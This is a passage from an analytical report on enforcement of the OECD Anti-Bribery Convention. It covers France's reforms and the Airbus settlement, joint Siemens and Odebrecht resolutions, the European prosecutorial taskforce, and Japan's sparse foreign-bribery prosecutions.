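France was the world's sixth-largest exporter, with big companies in arms, energy, transport and telecommunications. Its prosecutors had opened 33 proceedings since 2000. The Working Group listed another 38 allegations against French companies that had not even led to a preliminary investigation. French authorities called these cases "unknown", although France's delegates had received the list. The courts gave light penalties to those they convicted, with five-month suspended sentences in two cases and a €10,000 fine in the third.

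Only a public prosecutor could start a case about a bribe to an official from outside the European Union. For most other crimes, a victim could go to an investigating magistrate, an independent judge who directs complex inquiries, if the prosecutor did not act. Prosecutors answered to the minister of justice, who could order them in writing to prosecute a particular case. The minister could not lawfully order them to drop one, but the examiners did not rule out instructions by telephone. One magistrate said that prosecutors ended their reports on sensitive cases with the words "unless you advise otherwise, I envisage...", which amounted to asking for permission.

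French law also required the conduct to be a crime in the country where it took place. If a foreign subsidiary paid the bribe, prosecutors could charge the French parent as an accomplice only after a foreign court had established the subsidiary's offence in a final judgment.

Companies were liable only for offences that their "organs or representatives" had committed on their behalf. This was hard to prove, as the case of the aerospace and defence group Safran shows. In September 2012 a Paris court fined Safran €500,000 over bribes of €380,000 for a $214 million Nigerian identity card contract. It acquitted the two employees on trial, partly because they had acted for the company. The appeal court then acquitted Safran at the prosecutors' request. Neither employee had the formal authority to make the company liable, and nobody had prosecuted the one person who did.

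Even if convicted, a company could be fined no more than €750,000, and the courts hardly used confiscation or bans. Prosecutors, lawyers and business representatives all told the examiners that this maximum was derisory for a large exporter. The financial section of the Paris court had shrunk from 27 magistrates in 2007 to 18 in 2012, and the central anti-corruption police unit had 14 investigators for 79 cases. Arms companies could classify documents as defence secrets, and only a minister could declassify them.

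### American fines and the argument about sovereignty

Between 2010 and 2014, four French companies agreed to pay the United States more than $1.6 billion over foreign bribery. Technip, an engineering company, paid $338 million in 2010 over gas plants in Nigeria, and the telecommunications company Alcatel-Lucent paid $137 million later that year. The oil company Total paid $398 million in 2013 over contracts in Iran. In December 2014 Alstom, which built power plants and trains, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $772 million, at the time the largest criminal penalty under the FCPA.

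French courts eventually convicted Total and Alcatel for the same conduct. According to the OECD (2022), Total's French fine was €500,000, although the company had paid more than $30 million in bribes and made a net profit of $147 million. Alcatel's fine of €150,000 came more than ten years after its American settlement. The judges in the Total case declined to confiscate the profits because the American penalty had already covered them.

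Many French politicians saw the American cases as an attack on national sovereignty. General Electric was buying Alstom's power business when Alstom pleaded guilty, and some suspected that the prosecution had helped the American buyer. In 2019 Raphaël Gauvain, a member of parliament, argued in a report for the prime minister that such cases appeared to have economic motives. He wanted to strengthen France's "blocking statute", which forbids companies from giving business information to foreign authorities except through official channels. The Working Group's examiners later objected to this proposal and to the "defensive atmosphere" around it, because the statute was already slowing foreign investigations.

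Alstom's history weakens the case against the Americans. Mexico, Italy, Switzerland and the World Bank had all penalised companies in the group by early 2012. Swiss authorities had sent France information in 2006 and 2007, and French magistrates had opened two investigations but closed both. France could therefore have acted years before Alstom pleaded guilty in the United States.

The complaint still had some merit, because the fines went to the US Treasury and French companies had to open their files to a foreign government. France responded partly by withholding information and partly by prosecuting well enough at home that other states would leave it the larger share of a case.

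### A national financial prosecutor

The changes began in 2012, when a new justice minister promised, in circulars of July and September, to stop giving prosecutors instructions in individual cases. Parliament banned such instructions in July 2013. A decree of October 2013 set up a specialised police office for corruption and financial crime, and a law of December 2013 created the national financial prosecutor's office (PNF), which relies on that police office for its investigations. The PNF now handles almost all foreign bribery cases, which no longer depend on local prosecutors who may never have handled one before. The December 2013 law also raised the maximum fine for a company to €5 million or ten times the proceeds of the offence. Accredited anti-corruption organisations also gained the right to bring complaints that can start a prosecution.

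The Working Group praised the new office, as Compliance Week reported, but by late 2014 France had fully carried out only four of the group's 33 recommendations from 2012. In a public statement that October, the OECD (2014) acknowledged 24 new cases but expressed "serious concerns". Other countries had convicted French companies of foreign bribery, but France still had not.

### What Sapin II changed

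The law of December 2016 known as Sapin II, after the finance minister Michel Sapin, removed several of the obstacles that the Working Group had named. The bribe no longer had to be a crime where it took place. Prosecutors lost their monopoly on starting cases and no longer needed a foreign judgment before charging a French accomplice. The law did not change the rule on "organs or representatives", but it added two new ways of dealing with companies.

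The first is a duty to prevent corruption, which the French Anti-Corruption Agency (AFA) supervises. It applies to companies and groups with more than 500 employees and a turnover above €100 million, if the parent has its registered office in France. The AFA estimates that there are about 3,000 of them. They must have eight measures in place, including a code of conduct, a map of their corruption risks, accounting controls, an internal whistleblowing channel and checks on clients, suppliers and intermediaries.

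A company can breach this duty without paying any bribe. If the railway-signal maker in the earlier example were French and large enough, the AFA could object to the lack of checks on its agent even if the agent had not yet paid a bribe. In Britain, adequate procedures matter mainly as a defence after someone has paid one.

The penalties are modest, at up to €1 million for a company and €200,000 for a manager, and by 2021 the AFA's sanctions commission had never imposed one. The commission judges a company's procedures as they stand on the day of the hearing, so a company can escape a fine by fixing them after the audit. Business representatives told the examiners that the threat of a hearing had still made companies improve their procedures. The examiners doubted that this would last if the commission never imposed a fine.

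The other innovation is the *convention judiciaire d'intérêt public* (CJIP), or public interest judicial agreement, a settlement for companies but not individuals that is similar to a deferred prosecution agreement. The prosecutor can offer it at the end of a preliminary investigation, or later if an investigating magistrate sends the case back for that purpose. The company may have to pay a fine, compensate victims and spend up to three years improving its controls under the AFA's supervision. A judge reviews the agreement at a public hearing and can reject it. If that happens, the prosecutor may not use what the company said or handed over during the negotiations.

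If the judge approves the settlement, the company has no conviction and stays eligible for public contracts, which is a large part of the attraction for an exporter that sells to governments. A settlement also helps prosecutors, who do not have to prove which "organ or representative" committed the offence.

The fine has two parts. The first takes away the profit, which prosecutors calculate as the revenue from the contract won through bribery minus its direct costs other than the bribe. The second is a penalty, which rises if the bribery was serious or repeated and falls if the company reported itself, co-operated or improved its controls. The total may not exceed 30 percent of the company's average annual turnover over three years.

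Suppose the railway company earned €80 million from its contract and had direct costs of €68 million, not counting the €1 million bribe. The prosecutor would take the €12 million profit. Adding a penalty of half that amount would bring the fine to €18 million. The ceiling would matter only if the company's average turnover were below €60 million.

The OECD's data on the first five foreign bribery settlements show how this worked in practice:

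| Company | Where the bribery took place | Profit taken (€ million) | Penalty (€ million) | Total fine (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale, 2018 | Libya | 167.4 | 82.7 | 250.2 |
| Egis Avia, 2019 | Algeria | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Airbus, 2020 | Several countries | 1,053.4 | 1,029.8 | 2,083.1 |
| Bolloré, 2021 | Togo | 6.4 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Systra, 2021 | Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

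In the Société Générale case, France took exactly half of the bank's profit because it was sharing the case with the United States. Under a ministry circular, prosecutors should normally multiply the penalty by at least two, but the examiners could not fully work out from the five agreements how the PNF had done so. PNF staff said they had no fixed scale and negotiated the amount.

These fines were far larger than anything French courts had imposed. Between 2012 and 2021, the courts fined companies between €30,000 and €750,000 each for foreign bribery. But Airbus accounts for almost nine tenths of the settlement money, so the total is weak evidence of how France treats an ordinary exporter.

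### The Airbus settlement

Airbus had used a network of agents to win aircraft orders, some of whom bribed officials and airline executives. In 2016 it told British authorities that it had made inaccurate statements about its agents when applying for export credit. The PNF opened its investigation that July, and the SFO followed within weeks. The two agencies formed a joint team and divided the countries between them, while American prosecutors pursued their own case.

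Judges in all three countries approved the settlements on 31 January 2020. Airbus agreed to pay almost €3.6 billion:

| State | Amount (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2,083 | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 984 | 27% |
| United States | 531 | 15% |

The American amount also covered breaches of arms export rules. The Justice Department calculated a penalty of about $2.1 billion for the bribery alone, but gave Airbus credit for about $1.8 billion of its payment to France. It accepted that France and Britain had the stronger claim to the case. Airbus paid far more in France than in the United States, unlike Total and Alcatel, which had paid heavily in the United States and almost nothing in France.

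France also kept control of supervising Airbus. American settlements often require an outside monitor, who sees a good deal of a company's confidential business. In the Airbus case, the AFA carried out targeted audits over three years, for which the company set aside €8.5 million, and the PNF agreed to keep the British and American authorities informed. The PNF halved the penalty part of the fine because Airbus had already improved its controls.

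French officials told the OECD that the Airbus case showed their independence, because no economic consideration had stopped them from working with two other governments on a case involving a strategic industry. The case is good evidence that French prosecutors will take a very large sum from a company in which the French state owns shares. But the settlement also spared Airbus a conviction and possible exclusion from public contracts. French prosecutors therefore did not have to choose, as Wardle did over BAE, between pursuing a case and protecting something the government badly wanted to keep.

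### The 2021 review and the cases since

Between 2012 and the Phase 4 review, adopted in December 2021, France sanctioned 19 individuals and 23 companies in 14 cases. Fourteen of the companies were defendants in two cases about the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq. French authorities opened or continued 108 investigations between the previous review and Phase 4, compared with 33 in the twelve years before that.

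Only 13 percent of the 108 had led to sanctions, about the same proportion as in 2012. The comparable figure for Germany was 39 percent. The number of allegations that France had not investigated had risen from 38 to 85. PNF staff said they had to choose between cases because they and the police lacked resources. No French embassy or whistleblower had ever revealed a foreign bribery case, and foreign authorities were the first to detect France's two largest cases.

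The examiners also worried about how much depended on the CJIP. Investigators now spent their time checking what companies told them instead of searching for evidence themselves. Companies have reason to settle only if going to trial would be worse, and French law still made it hard to convict them. In June 2021 France's highest criminal court had upheld Alcatel's conviction on the basis of the group's general policy, without identifying who had acted for the company, but it was unclear whether other judges would follow that ruling.

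No individual had yet received a sentence in any of the five settled cases. In the Bolloré case, three executives offered to plead guilty on the day the company settled. The judge approved the company's agreement but rejected theirs, which left them facing trial after they had admitted guilt. Executives who have seen this may well hesitate to help a company settle. The Working Group asked France to co-ordinate company settlements and individual guilty pleas better.

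Three weeks before the Working Group adopted its report, parliament limited preliminary investigations to two or three years. The PNF's investigation of Airbus had taken three and a half years, and its investigation of Systra four. The Working Group urged France to allow more time for foreign bribery investigations and to protect the roles of the PNF and the AFA, both of which had critics in French politics. It asked France to report orally within a year on those roles and on resources, and to report in writing in December 2023 on all its recommendations.

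The PNF has continued to bring cases while the United States has retreated. In March 2025, the month after Trump's order, the PNF joined British and Swiss prosecutors in a taskforce, although this gave them no shared jurisdiction. Late that year, France concluded a settlement in co-ordination with Estonia and Ukraine, according to Bonucci and Maia Daniel. Ukraine was not yet a party to the Convention. This is only one case, but it suggests that France can co-ordinate a settlement without the United States or Britain.

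In March 2026 the PNF settled with the American subsidiary of Balt, the French medical-device maker that the Justice Department had declined to prosecute. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2026* (2026) puts the French fine at €1,765,493, after a deduction for the profits Balt gave up in the United States. Balt must also follow a three-year compliance programme. The doctor who allegedly took the bribes worked at a French public hospital, so the case was foreign bribery under American law but domestic bribery under French law. The settlement was the PNF's 31st CJIP, a count that includes cases of tax fraud and other offences.

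Also in March 2026, investigating magistrates ordered the billionaire Vincent Bolloré and two other executives of the group to stand trial over alleged bribery in Togo. Morrison Foerster reported that the trial was due in December, almost six years after the company settled.

### Peer review, foreign prosecutors or scandal

The Working Group probably deserves credit for the detailed legal changes. In 2012 it asked France to raise the maximum fine, end the prosecutors' monopoly and stop requiring that the bribe be a crime abroad. France did all three within five years, and the OECD says one aim of Sapin II was to carry out some of its recommendations. But the Working Group had already asked for an end to the monopoly and for more resources after its 2004 review, with little result. Its criticism had not changed much by 2012, so something else probably explains why France acted when it did.

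Domestic politics most likely explains the first reforms. François Hollande had promised in his 2012 presidential campaign to end government intervention in individual cases, and his justice minister issued both circulars before the Working Group adopted its report. In March 2013 the budget minister, Jérôme Cahuzac, resigned over a secret foreign bank account, which he admitted to in April. Hollande announced a specialised financial prosecutor within days. The law that created the PNF was formally about "tax evasion and serious economic and financial crime", so foreign bribery cases gained a strong prosecutor largely because of the Cahuzac scandal.

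The CJIP is easier to connect with the American cases. Parliament created it two years after Alstom's plea, and it resembles the agreements that American prosecutors had used against Total and Technip. France told the OECD that the CJIP was meant to deal with the growing number of states claiming jurisdiction over the same bribery and the need to co-ordinate their penalties, a problem that arises only when other states prosecute. It cited the parliamentary debates and the minister's speech presenting the law. France gave this account several years later, to reviewers it wanted to impress, but it fits the order of events and how prosecutors used the CJIP. Statistical studies of other countries also link foreign prosecutions to more enforcement at home.

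Each of the three pressures probably depended on the others. Without the PNF, France would have had nobody able to join the SFO and the Justice Department as an equal in negotiating with Airbus. Without the CJIP, the PNF would have had to take Airbus to court under the rule that had led to Safran's acquittal. French justice officials posted abroad told the examiners that France could not have resolved the Airbus and Société Générale cases any other way.

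American pressure also worked only where Americans could prosecute. It gave France a reason to settle with large companies before someone else did, but little reason to look into the 85 allegations that it had never investigated. The Working Group had repeatedly criticised France's rule on corporate liability, which mattered most in cases that only France would bring, but the rule was still in place in 2021.

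## Siemens and Odebrecht, settled by several states at once

France settled with Airbus through a multijurisdictional resolution, in which two or more states co-ordinate their penalties for the same bribery scheme. The practice began in December 2008, when German and American authorities settled with Siemens, a German engineering group, on the same day. In December 2016 Brazil, the United States and Switzerland settled jointly with Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company that had paid bribes in twelve countries. A Brazilian Supreme Court judge has since thrown out the evidence Odebrecht handed over.

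Several states can have jurisdiction over the same case because each part of a scheme may fall under a different state's law. In the railway example, state A could prosecute the company for bribery, state B could prosecute its own official for taking the money, and state C could investigate the agent's bank account for money laundering. American authorities could also act if the company's shares traded in New York. Article 4 requires states to consult but does not determine which of them should take the case.

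A company facing bribery cases in several countries usually wants to settle them all at once. If it admits the facts in one country, prosecutors elsewhere may use the admission, and it cannot tell its shareholders what the bribery will cost until the last case is over. Prosecutors benefit too, since each may hold evidence the others need.

### How Germany and the United States divided the Siemens case

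Siemens listed its shares in New York in March 2001. Over the next six years it made about $1.36 billion in suspect payments, according to the Department of Justice's *Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty* (2008). Some of the money came from slush funds and "cash desks", and much of it went through supposed business consultants. The department concluded that Siemens intended $805.5 million at least partly for foreign officials, but could not establish the purpose of the rest. A senior SEC official put the bribes at more than $1.4 billion, apparently using a broader count.

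Siemens's Argentine subsidiary paid officials about $31 million in connection with a $1 billion national identity card project. Siemens also paid bribes over two metro systems in Venezuela and a mobile telephone project in Bangladesh. In Iraq, four subsidiaries won 42 contracts under the UN's Oil-for-Food programme by inflating their prices by about 10 percent and paying kickbacks to the government. The kickbacks came to at least $1.7 million, and the contracts earned more than $38 million in profit.

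Germany uncovered the case. Munich prosecutors searched Siemens offices and employees' homes, and the company then disclosed possible violations to the Justice Department. It also began an enormous internal investigation and shared the results. The SEC (2008) considered an amnesty for lower-level employees essential to finding out how far the bribery went. The two countries exchanged evidence under the Convention's rules on legal assistance, and divided the penalties as follows:

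| Authority | Basis of the case | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Munich prosecutors, October 2007 | Corrupt payments by the telecommunications group | 287 |
| Munich prosecutors, December 2008 | Failure to supervise staff in the other groups | 569 |
| US Justice Department, December 2008 | False accounts and inadequate controls; conspiracy by three subsidiaries | 450 |
| SEC, December 2008 | Civil complaint over bribery, accounts and controls | 350 |

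Germany therefore received slightly more than half of the total. The parent company pleaded guilty in Washington only to accounting and control offences, so it avoided a bribery conviction, which might have cost it public contracts. It had to accept an outside monitor for four years. According to Davis Polk, the company's law firm, Siemens suggested Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, who became the first monitor from outside the United States.

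Under German law, a company cannot commit a crime, but prosecutors can fine it under the law on regulatory offences if someone in a leading position broke the law or failed to supervise the staff. Article 2 of the Convention allows this. When prosecutors charge a failure to supervise, they need not prove that the board ordered any bribes.

The weakness is in the penalties. When Siemens settled, German law capped the punitive part of such a fine at €1 million, although prosecutors could also take the profits. Only €1.25 million of the €596 million that Siemens agreed to pay in Munich was punitive. Parliament raised the cap to €10 million in 2013.

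Taking away the profit only puts a company back where it would have been without the bribe, so bribery is still profitable on average if the company has a good chance of escaping detection. A company that expects to earn €12 million from a corrupt contract, with a one-in-four chance of losing that profit, still gains €9 million on average. Germany could find the case and recover the proceeds, but most of the punishment beyond that came from the American criminal fine.

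German prosecutors must normally charge a person when they have enough evidence, but they can choose whether to proceed against a company. This helps explain why Germany has sanctioned many individuals for foreign bribery but far fewer companies.

### Odebrecht's bribery department

Odebrecht had a department for paying bribes, called the Division of Structured Operations. It managed a "shadow" budget on its own computer system, where staff requested payments and tracked them in spreadsheets, Global Construction Review reported. They wrote to outside financial operators by secure email and instant message, using codenames. The company's finance department and some subsidiaries supplied the money, which the division moved through a series of offshore entities. One subsidiary, the petrochemical company Braskem, paid in as much as $250 million. Braskem used about $75 million of that to bribe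 Brazilian officials, according to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse.

Between 2001 and 2016 Odebrecht paid about $788 million in bribes linked to more than 100 projects. Transparency International's *Odebrecht bribery scandal* (2026) lists twelve countries involved: ten in Latin America, including Brazil, plus Angola and Mozambique.

The scheme's connection to the United States was fairly weak. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Odebrecht and Braskem to Plead Guilty to Bribery* reports that two employees held meetings about the scheme in Miami in 2014 and 2015, and that people living in the United States owned or ran some of the offshore entities. Odebrecht also moved some of the money through bank accounts in New York.

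Odebrecht and Braskem pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2016 and agreed to pay at least $3.5 billion to the three countries, according to the Department of Justice's *Odebrecht and Braskem Plead Guilty*. Odebrecht agreed that $4.5 billion was an appropriate fine but could afford only $2.6 billion, according to Univision's *Odebrecht, Braskem plead guilty in U.S. after Brazil bribe probe*. Braskem owed $957 million. Most of the combined sum was to go to Brazil.

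Brazil was Odebrecht's home state, and the company had bribed officials there and in eleven other countries. The Brazilian authorities concentrated on the bribery at home. In 2018 the comptroller general's office, which enforces the corporate anti-corruption law, reached its own leniency agreement with Odebrecht. Such agreements are Brazil's usual way of resolving cases against companies without a trial. This one set sanctions of R$2.7 billion, about $532 million, of which only R$40 million was for foreign bribery.

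Odebrecht also had to seek settlements with the eleven other countries. It has told the Brazilian authorities that it reached six, but Mozambique's prosecutor general denies that there is one with Mozambique. The deadline was extended from three years to six and then passed, apparently without consequences. These figures come from Transparency International – Brazil's *Briefing Paper on Brazil's Implementation of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026).

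### The annulled evidence

In September 2023 José Antonio Dias Toffoli, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, ruling alone, barred the use of all evidence derived from Odebrecht's leniency agreement with federal prosecutors. The evidence included data from Drousys and MyWebDay, the division's computer systems. Prosecutors in many countries had built their cases on this data. Toffoli held that the Brazilian prosecutors had not sent their requests for foreign evidence through the proper central authority. Transparency International – Brazil objects that the responsible department of the justice ministry found formal requests. The organization also accuses Toffoli of a conflict of interest, citing press reports that some of the material concerned him.

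More than 100 defendants in Brazil have since benefited from the ruling. At least 28 people and companies facing cases in eight other jurisdictions, including former presidents of Panama and Peru, have also won favourable decisions. Some of these decisions bar Brazilian authorities from helping foreign investigators. In September 2025 Brazil told Peru that it would end all legal co-operation on the Odebrecht scheme.

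Transparency International – Brazil considers this possibly the most serious breach of the Convention by any party. Six of the eight jurisdictions are parties to the Convention and can claim help under it in foreign bribery cases. But Peru was mostly prosecuting its own politicians for taking money, which the Convention does not cover, so it is less clear that Article 9 obliged Brazil to help with those cases. The duty would plainly apply if another party needed the same records to prosecute a company for bribing Peruvian officials.

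The Working Group has been more cautious. It adopted its Phase 4 report on Brazil a month after the ruling and decided to monitor the ruling's effects on leniency agreements and legal assistance. The OECD's *Brazil must make urgent key reforms* also mentions concern that perceived threats to prosecutors' independence were having a chilling effect. In March 2024 the Group asked Brazil for more updates.

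Brazil presented its two-year follow-up report in March 2026. According to the OECD (2026), Brazil conceded that it could not share the challenged evidence but said it still helped other countries effectively in other cases. It had recently completed three joint resolutions with the United States and Singapore. Brazil's account is hard to reconcile with the decision on Peru, which covers the whole Odebrecht scheme and not only the computer files.

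The Working Group found that Brazil had fully implemented only four of the Group's 35 recommendations and that its penalties for foreign bribery were still lower than those for domestic bribery, in violation of Article 3. Transparency International's Brazilian chapter had asked the Group to send a high-level mission, but the Group instead asked Brazil for an action plan and another written report in March 2027.

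Brazil's overall foreign bribery record is modest but has improved. By 2023 it had sanctioned three companies: Odebrecht and two other construction firms, OAS and Engevix. All three cases came from Lava Jato ("Car Wash"), the investigation into corruption at the state oil company Petrobras. The Working Group doubted that Brazil could keep up enforcement after that investigation closed. Federal police have since opened four inquiries, and courts have convicted several people in two new cases, though the defendants have appealed.

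Odebrecht, now called Novonor, has paid little of what it owes in Brazil. By February 2026 it had paid 6.5 percent of the sanctions in its agreement with the comptroller general. In February 2024 Toffoli suspended a separate fine of R$8.5 billion owed under the prosecutors' agreement. The government has also renegotiated the comptroller general's agreements with all three construction firms. The OECD found that this changed the terms of payment without lowering the sanctions, whereas Transparency International – Brazil calculated discounts of 50 percent. Both seem to be describing the same terms. The companies may use past tax losses to pay part of the debt, so they will pay much less cash even though the nominal penalty is unchanged.

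By September 2026 the full court had still not heard any of the three appeals against the 2023 ruling. Freitas (2026) reports in *Transparência Internacional tenta reverter anulação de provas da Odebrecht* that Transparency International – Brazil and 29 other organisations wrote to the Working Group that month. They asked the Working Group to urge the court to hear the appeals, to survey its own members about the damage, and to advise affected countries to obtain the same data from Switzerland, where it originated.

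Odebrecht cases in Peru have been collapsing. In August 2026 Toffoli annulled the evidence that Brazil had sent to Peru about Alejandro Toledo, a former president serving a 20-year sentence for taking Odebrecht's bribes. The decision did not take immediate effect, according to Vega Lavado's *Alejandro Toledo* (2026). Escala's *Tres reveses recientes hacen tambalear el caso Odebrecht en la región* (2026) reports that it was one of three setbacks within three months in cases against former Peruvian presidents. Peru's Constitutional Court then annulled a money-laundering case against Lourdes Flores Nano, a former presidential candidate, which concerned alleged campaign contributions from Odebrecht and another company, according to Panamá América's *Caída en cadena de los emblemáticos casos de Odebrecht en Perú* (2026).

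*Argentina Finally Convicts Officials in the Odebrecht Bribery Scandal* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that an Argentine court convicted three former officials in June 2026, two decades after the events. Odebrecht's guilty plea in the United States also stands, because a Brazilian judge has no power over it. Involving several states therefore prevents any one of them from undoing the whole settlement. Cases against individual officials are less protected because they often depend on evidence from a single source.

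### What 31 joint settlements have in common

The OECD examined all such cases between December 2008 and March 2026 in *Sanctioning foreign bribery through multijurisdictional resolutions* (2026). It found 31, in which 12 jurisdictions concluded 114 resolutions with at least 74 companies. All but one were non-trial resolutions. The sanctions totalled more than $33.7 billion in 2024 dollars.

The United States took part in all 31 cases and accounted for about 58 percent of the resolutions, according to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases*. Brazil had 15 percent, the United Kingdom 7, Switzerland 6 and France 4. Germany is not among the five most active countries, although it took part in the first case. Only 12 jurisdictions have ever joined such a resolution, so at least 34 of the Convention's 46 parties have not.

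Settlements are easier to co-ordinate than trials in several countries because prosecutors can control when a settlement happens. In 21 of the 31 cases, the states settled at roughly the same time. In the other ten, they acted one after another, and the later states took account of what the company had already paid.

Companies need an arrangement like this because the rule against double jeopardy, which bars a second trial for the same offence, usually applies only within one legal system. American prosecutors can bring a case after a foreign conviction. EU members generally have to respect one another's final judgments, but this does not bind countries outside the EU. A company that has settled in one country may therefore have no legal protection against prosecution in another.

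Prosecutors deal with the problem mainly by crediting, which means deducting some or all of what a company pays another state. Suppose the railway company is French and owes France €18 million, made up of €12 million in profit and a €6 million penalty. American authorities calculate the same profit and a €10 million penalty, for a total of €22 million. If both states collected in full, the company would pay €40 million. With full crediting, the United States would deduct the French €18 million and collect €4 million.

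The company then pays €22 million, the same as if France had stayed out of the case, but France keeps most of the money. Crediting thus gives a home state a financial reason to enforce its own law, at little or no extra cost to its company. Adding another prosecutor may therefore not increase the punishment, and the benefit for deterrence has to come from a better chance of detection or stronger evidence.

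Double jeopardy can also be a problem within a single country. In a case that is still pending, three Brazilian political parties have asked the Supreme Federal Court to annul older leniency agreements, partly because several authorities had settled with the same companies over the same conduct. The reporting justice's proposed ruling could stop federal prosecutors from settling without the comptroller general. The Working Group is watching this closely because the comptroller general's office belongs to the executive and is less independent than the prosecutors. Companies are unlikely to confess if they doubt that an agreement will hold, and prosecutors have reported fewer requests for leniency agreements since 2022, which they attribute to the legal uncertainty.

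### Who decides and who gets the money

The American role in every case supports what Kevin Davis, a law professor at New York University, calls the "anti-imperialist critique" in *Between Impunity and Imperialism* (2019). This critique accepts that foreign bribery is a serious problem but objects to a few rich countries imposing their laws and priorities on everyone else. Davis contrasts it with an "OECD paradigm", which holds that penalties should be as stiff as possible and that as many agencies as possible should enforce the law, on the theory that every additional prosecutor raises the chance of catching a bribe.

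Davis used Odebrecht as an example at a launch event for the book, according to NYU Law's *Global Crackdown*. He agreed that the company deserved prosecution, but asked whether Americans should decide on sanctions that would affect people in Peru, Brazil, Panama and the Dominican Republic. A fine that bankrupts a builder, for instance, may leave another country with a half-finished road. Davis also asked Americans to imagine France prosecuting Donald Trump. He does not want to abandon the present system, but thinks that too few prosecutors make the decisions and that more countries should have a say.

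A related complaint is that authorities in Germany and the United States were to receive the entire $1.6 billion from Siemens, although the bribes had distorted public contracts in other countries, such as Argentina and Bangladesh.

The OECD's figures are a partial reply. The settlements allocated an estimated $12.6 billion, or 37 percent of the total, to states whose officials had taken the bribes. Nearly 86 percent of the cases since 2019 have included at least one such state, and according to the OECD, those that co-operated always received compensation or some other recovery. Many of them would probably have recovered little on their own. Susan Rose-Ackerman, a Yale scholar of corruption who spoke at the same event as Davis, doubted that impunity and imperialism were the only options.

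By 2023, joint resolutions had allocated about $5.6 billion to Brazil, roughly 44 percent of that $12.6 billion, although the two figures may not use the same year's prices. Brazil has the prosecutors and laws to negotiate with Washington, and was the home state of some of the companies. A poor country with weak prosecutors gets much less from a rule that rewards co-operation. Countries also may not receive all the money allocated to them, as Odebrecht's unpaid debts show.

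States could change this without waiting for every country to build a strong prosecution service. *Stepping up the fight against foreign bribery (CoSP11 special event)*, the Basel Institute on Governance's summary of a December 2025 panel, describes a proposal to use fines and confiscated profits to compensate victims directly or to pay for anti-corruption work that benefits them.

### What the European taskforce can replace

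Britain's SFO, France's PNF and the Swiss attorney general's office set up the International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce in March 2025. The PNF's head said the three agencies had already worked together for ten years. According to HSF Kramer's *New International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce announced*, a Leaders' Group exchanges ideas on strategy and a working group proposes co-operation on individual cases. The agencies have invited others to join.

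The taskforce can take over much of the practical work of co-ordination, including sharing intelligence, deciding who investigates which part of a scheme and announcing settlements together. France and Britain did most of this in the Airbus case, and Switzerland has long experience of tracing bribes through its banks. Each member can settle with a company without a trial, and Britain can prosecute some foreign companies under section 7.

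The taskforce cannot replace the reach of American law. Paul, Weiss' *The New International Anti-Corruption Prosecutorial Taskforce* explains that it has no powers of its own and that each member still needs a connection between the case and its own country. The United States can often find one in a New York stock listing or a payment through an American bank. Swiss prosecutors had a role in the Odebrecht case, but Britain and France probably could not have brought a major case against a Brazilian builder working mainly in Latin America. The members also have nothing comparable to the SEC's civil cases over poor controls.

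The three countries also have limited capacity. Together they account for about 17 percent of the resolutions the OECD counted, less than a third of the American share. More members would help, and Germany would be an obvious candidate because it has large exporters and experienced investigators.

It is also unclear how readily companies would settle if they no longer feared the US Justice Department. The OECD's cases provide no evidence on this, because the United States was involved in all of them. France's recent settlement with a company, co-ordinated with Estonia and Ukraine, may be an early example of states working together without the United States, though the OECD evidently did not count it, perhaps because only France penalised the company. A settlement with European authorities would not bind American prosecutors, so a company that pays in France or Britain has to consider whether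 a later US administration will reopen the matter and whether it will credit what the company has already paid.

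## Japan and Mexico, parties with few or no cases

Most parties to the Convention have never taken part in a joint settlement, and some have hardly prosecuted anyone. Japan is one of the world's largest exporters, but it concluded only five foreign bribery cases in the Convention's first twenty years. Mexico had not taken a case past the investigation stage by 2022, and in March 2025 it had no investigations under way. The Working Group has reviewed both countries repeatedly and asked them for more enforcement each time. Japan has changed much of its law as a result, though prosecutions have been slower to follow.

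### Japan's record beside its exports

The table compares Japan with some other exporters, using OECD (2022) figures on criminal sanctions for foreign bribery up to the end of 2021.

| Party | Share of world exports | Individuals sanctioned | Companies sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3.31% | 13 | 2 |
| France | 3.20% | 23 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 3.13% | 25 | 16 |
| Netherlands | 3.10% | 2 | 9 |
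| South Korea | 2.72% | 25 | 9 |
| Ireland | 2.44% | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 1.91% | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 1.81% | 2 | 0 |

Japan had also penalised six companies in administrative proceedings, which the table leaves out.

Export share is only a rough guide to how much bribery to expect. A company that sells car parts to a private manufacturer deals with fewer officials than one that builds power plants. According to the OECD's *Phase 4 Report on Japan* (2019), 55 percent of Japan's foreign investment was in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Australia, where the risk of bribery is fairly low. But Japanese companies also build railways and power plants in South-East Asia, and Japan had launched about $200 billion of infrastructure projects in Asia, Africa and the South Pacific. The reviewers considered Japan's exposure relatively high.

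### From 46 allegations to five cases

By June 2019 the reviewers knew of 46 allegations of foreign bribery against Japanese companies and nationals since 1999, although Japan warned that its information might be incomplete. Germany, whose economy is roughly similar in size, had uncovered and investigated 121 cases in about six years.

Japanese authorities had investigated 30 of the 46 allegations. They had dropped 13 of those investigations and still had 12 open. The other five had led to the convictions of 12 individuals and two companies.

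Japan had found few of the allegations itself. Half came from the Working Group, whose Secretariat collects public reports of foreign bribery in a list called the Matrix. Nine of the 12 open investigations started from the Matrix, and the foreign ministry had referred the other three. Eleven of the 12 began shortly before the examiners visited Tokyo or after they had left, although some of the allegations had been in the Matrix for years. Japan said that the only step its investigators had taken in the Matrix cases was to request legal assistance from the countries whose officials had allegedly been bribed. The review probably prompted these investigations, which suggests that little would have happened without it.

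Allegations usually went through the Ministry of Justice before they reached a prosecutor. The ministry had tried to "clarify" at least ten of them, which it had never done for any other offence. The reviewers thought its involvement might have contributed to delays of between one and nine years. They also saw a risk of undue influence under Article 5, because the ministry could hold back an inconvenient case, though they did not find that it had done so.

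Delay was especially harmful because the limitation period was short. Prosecutors had dropped seven investigations since 2011, three of them mainly because the period had expired.

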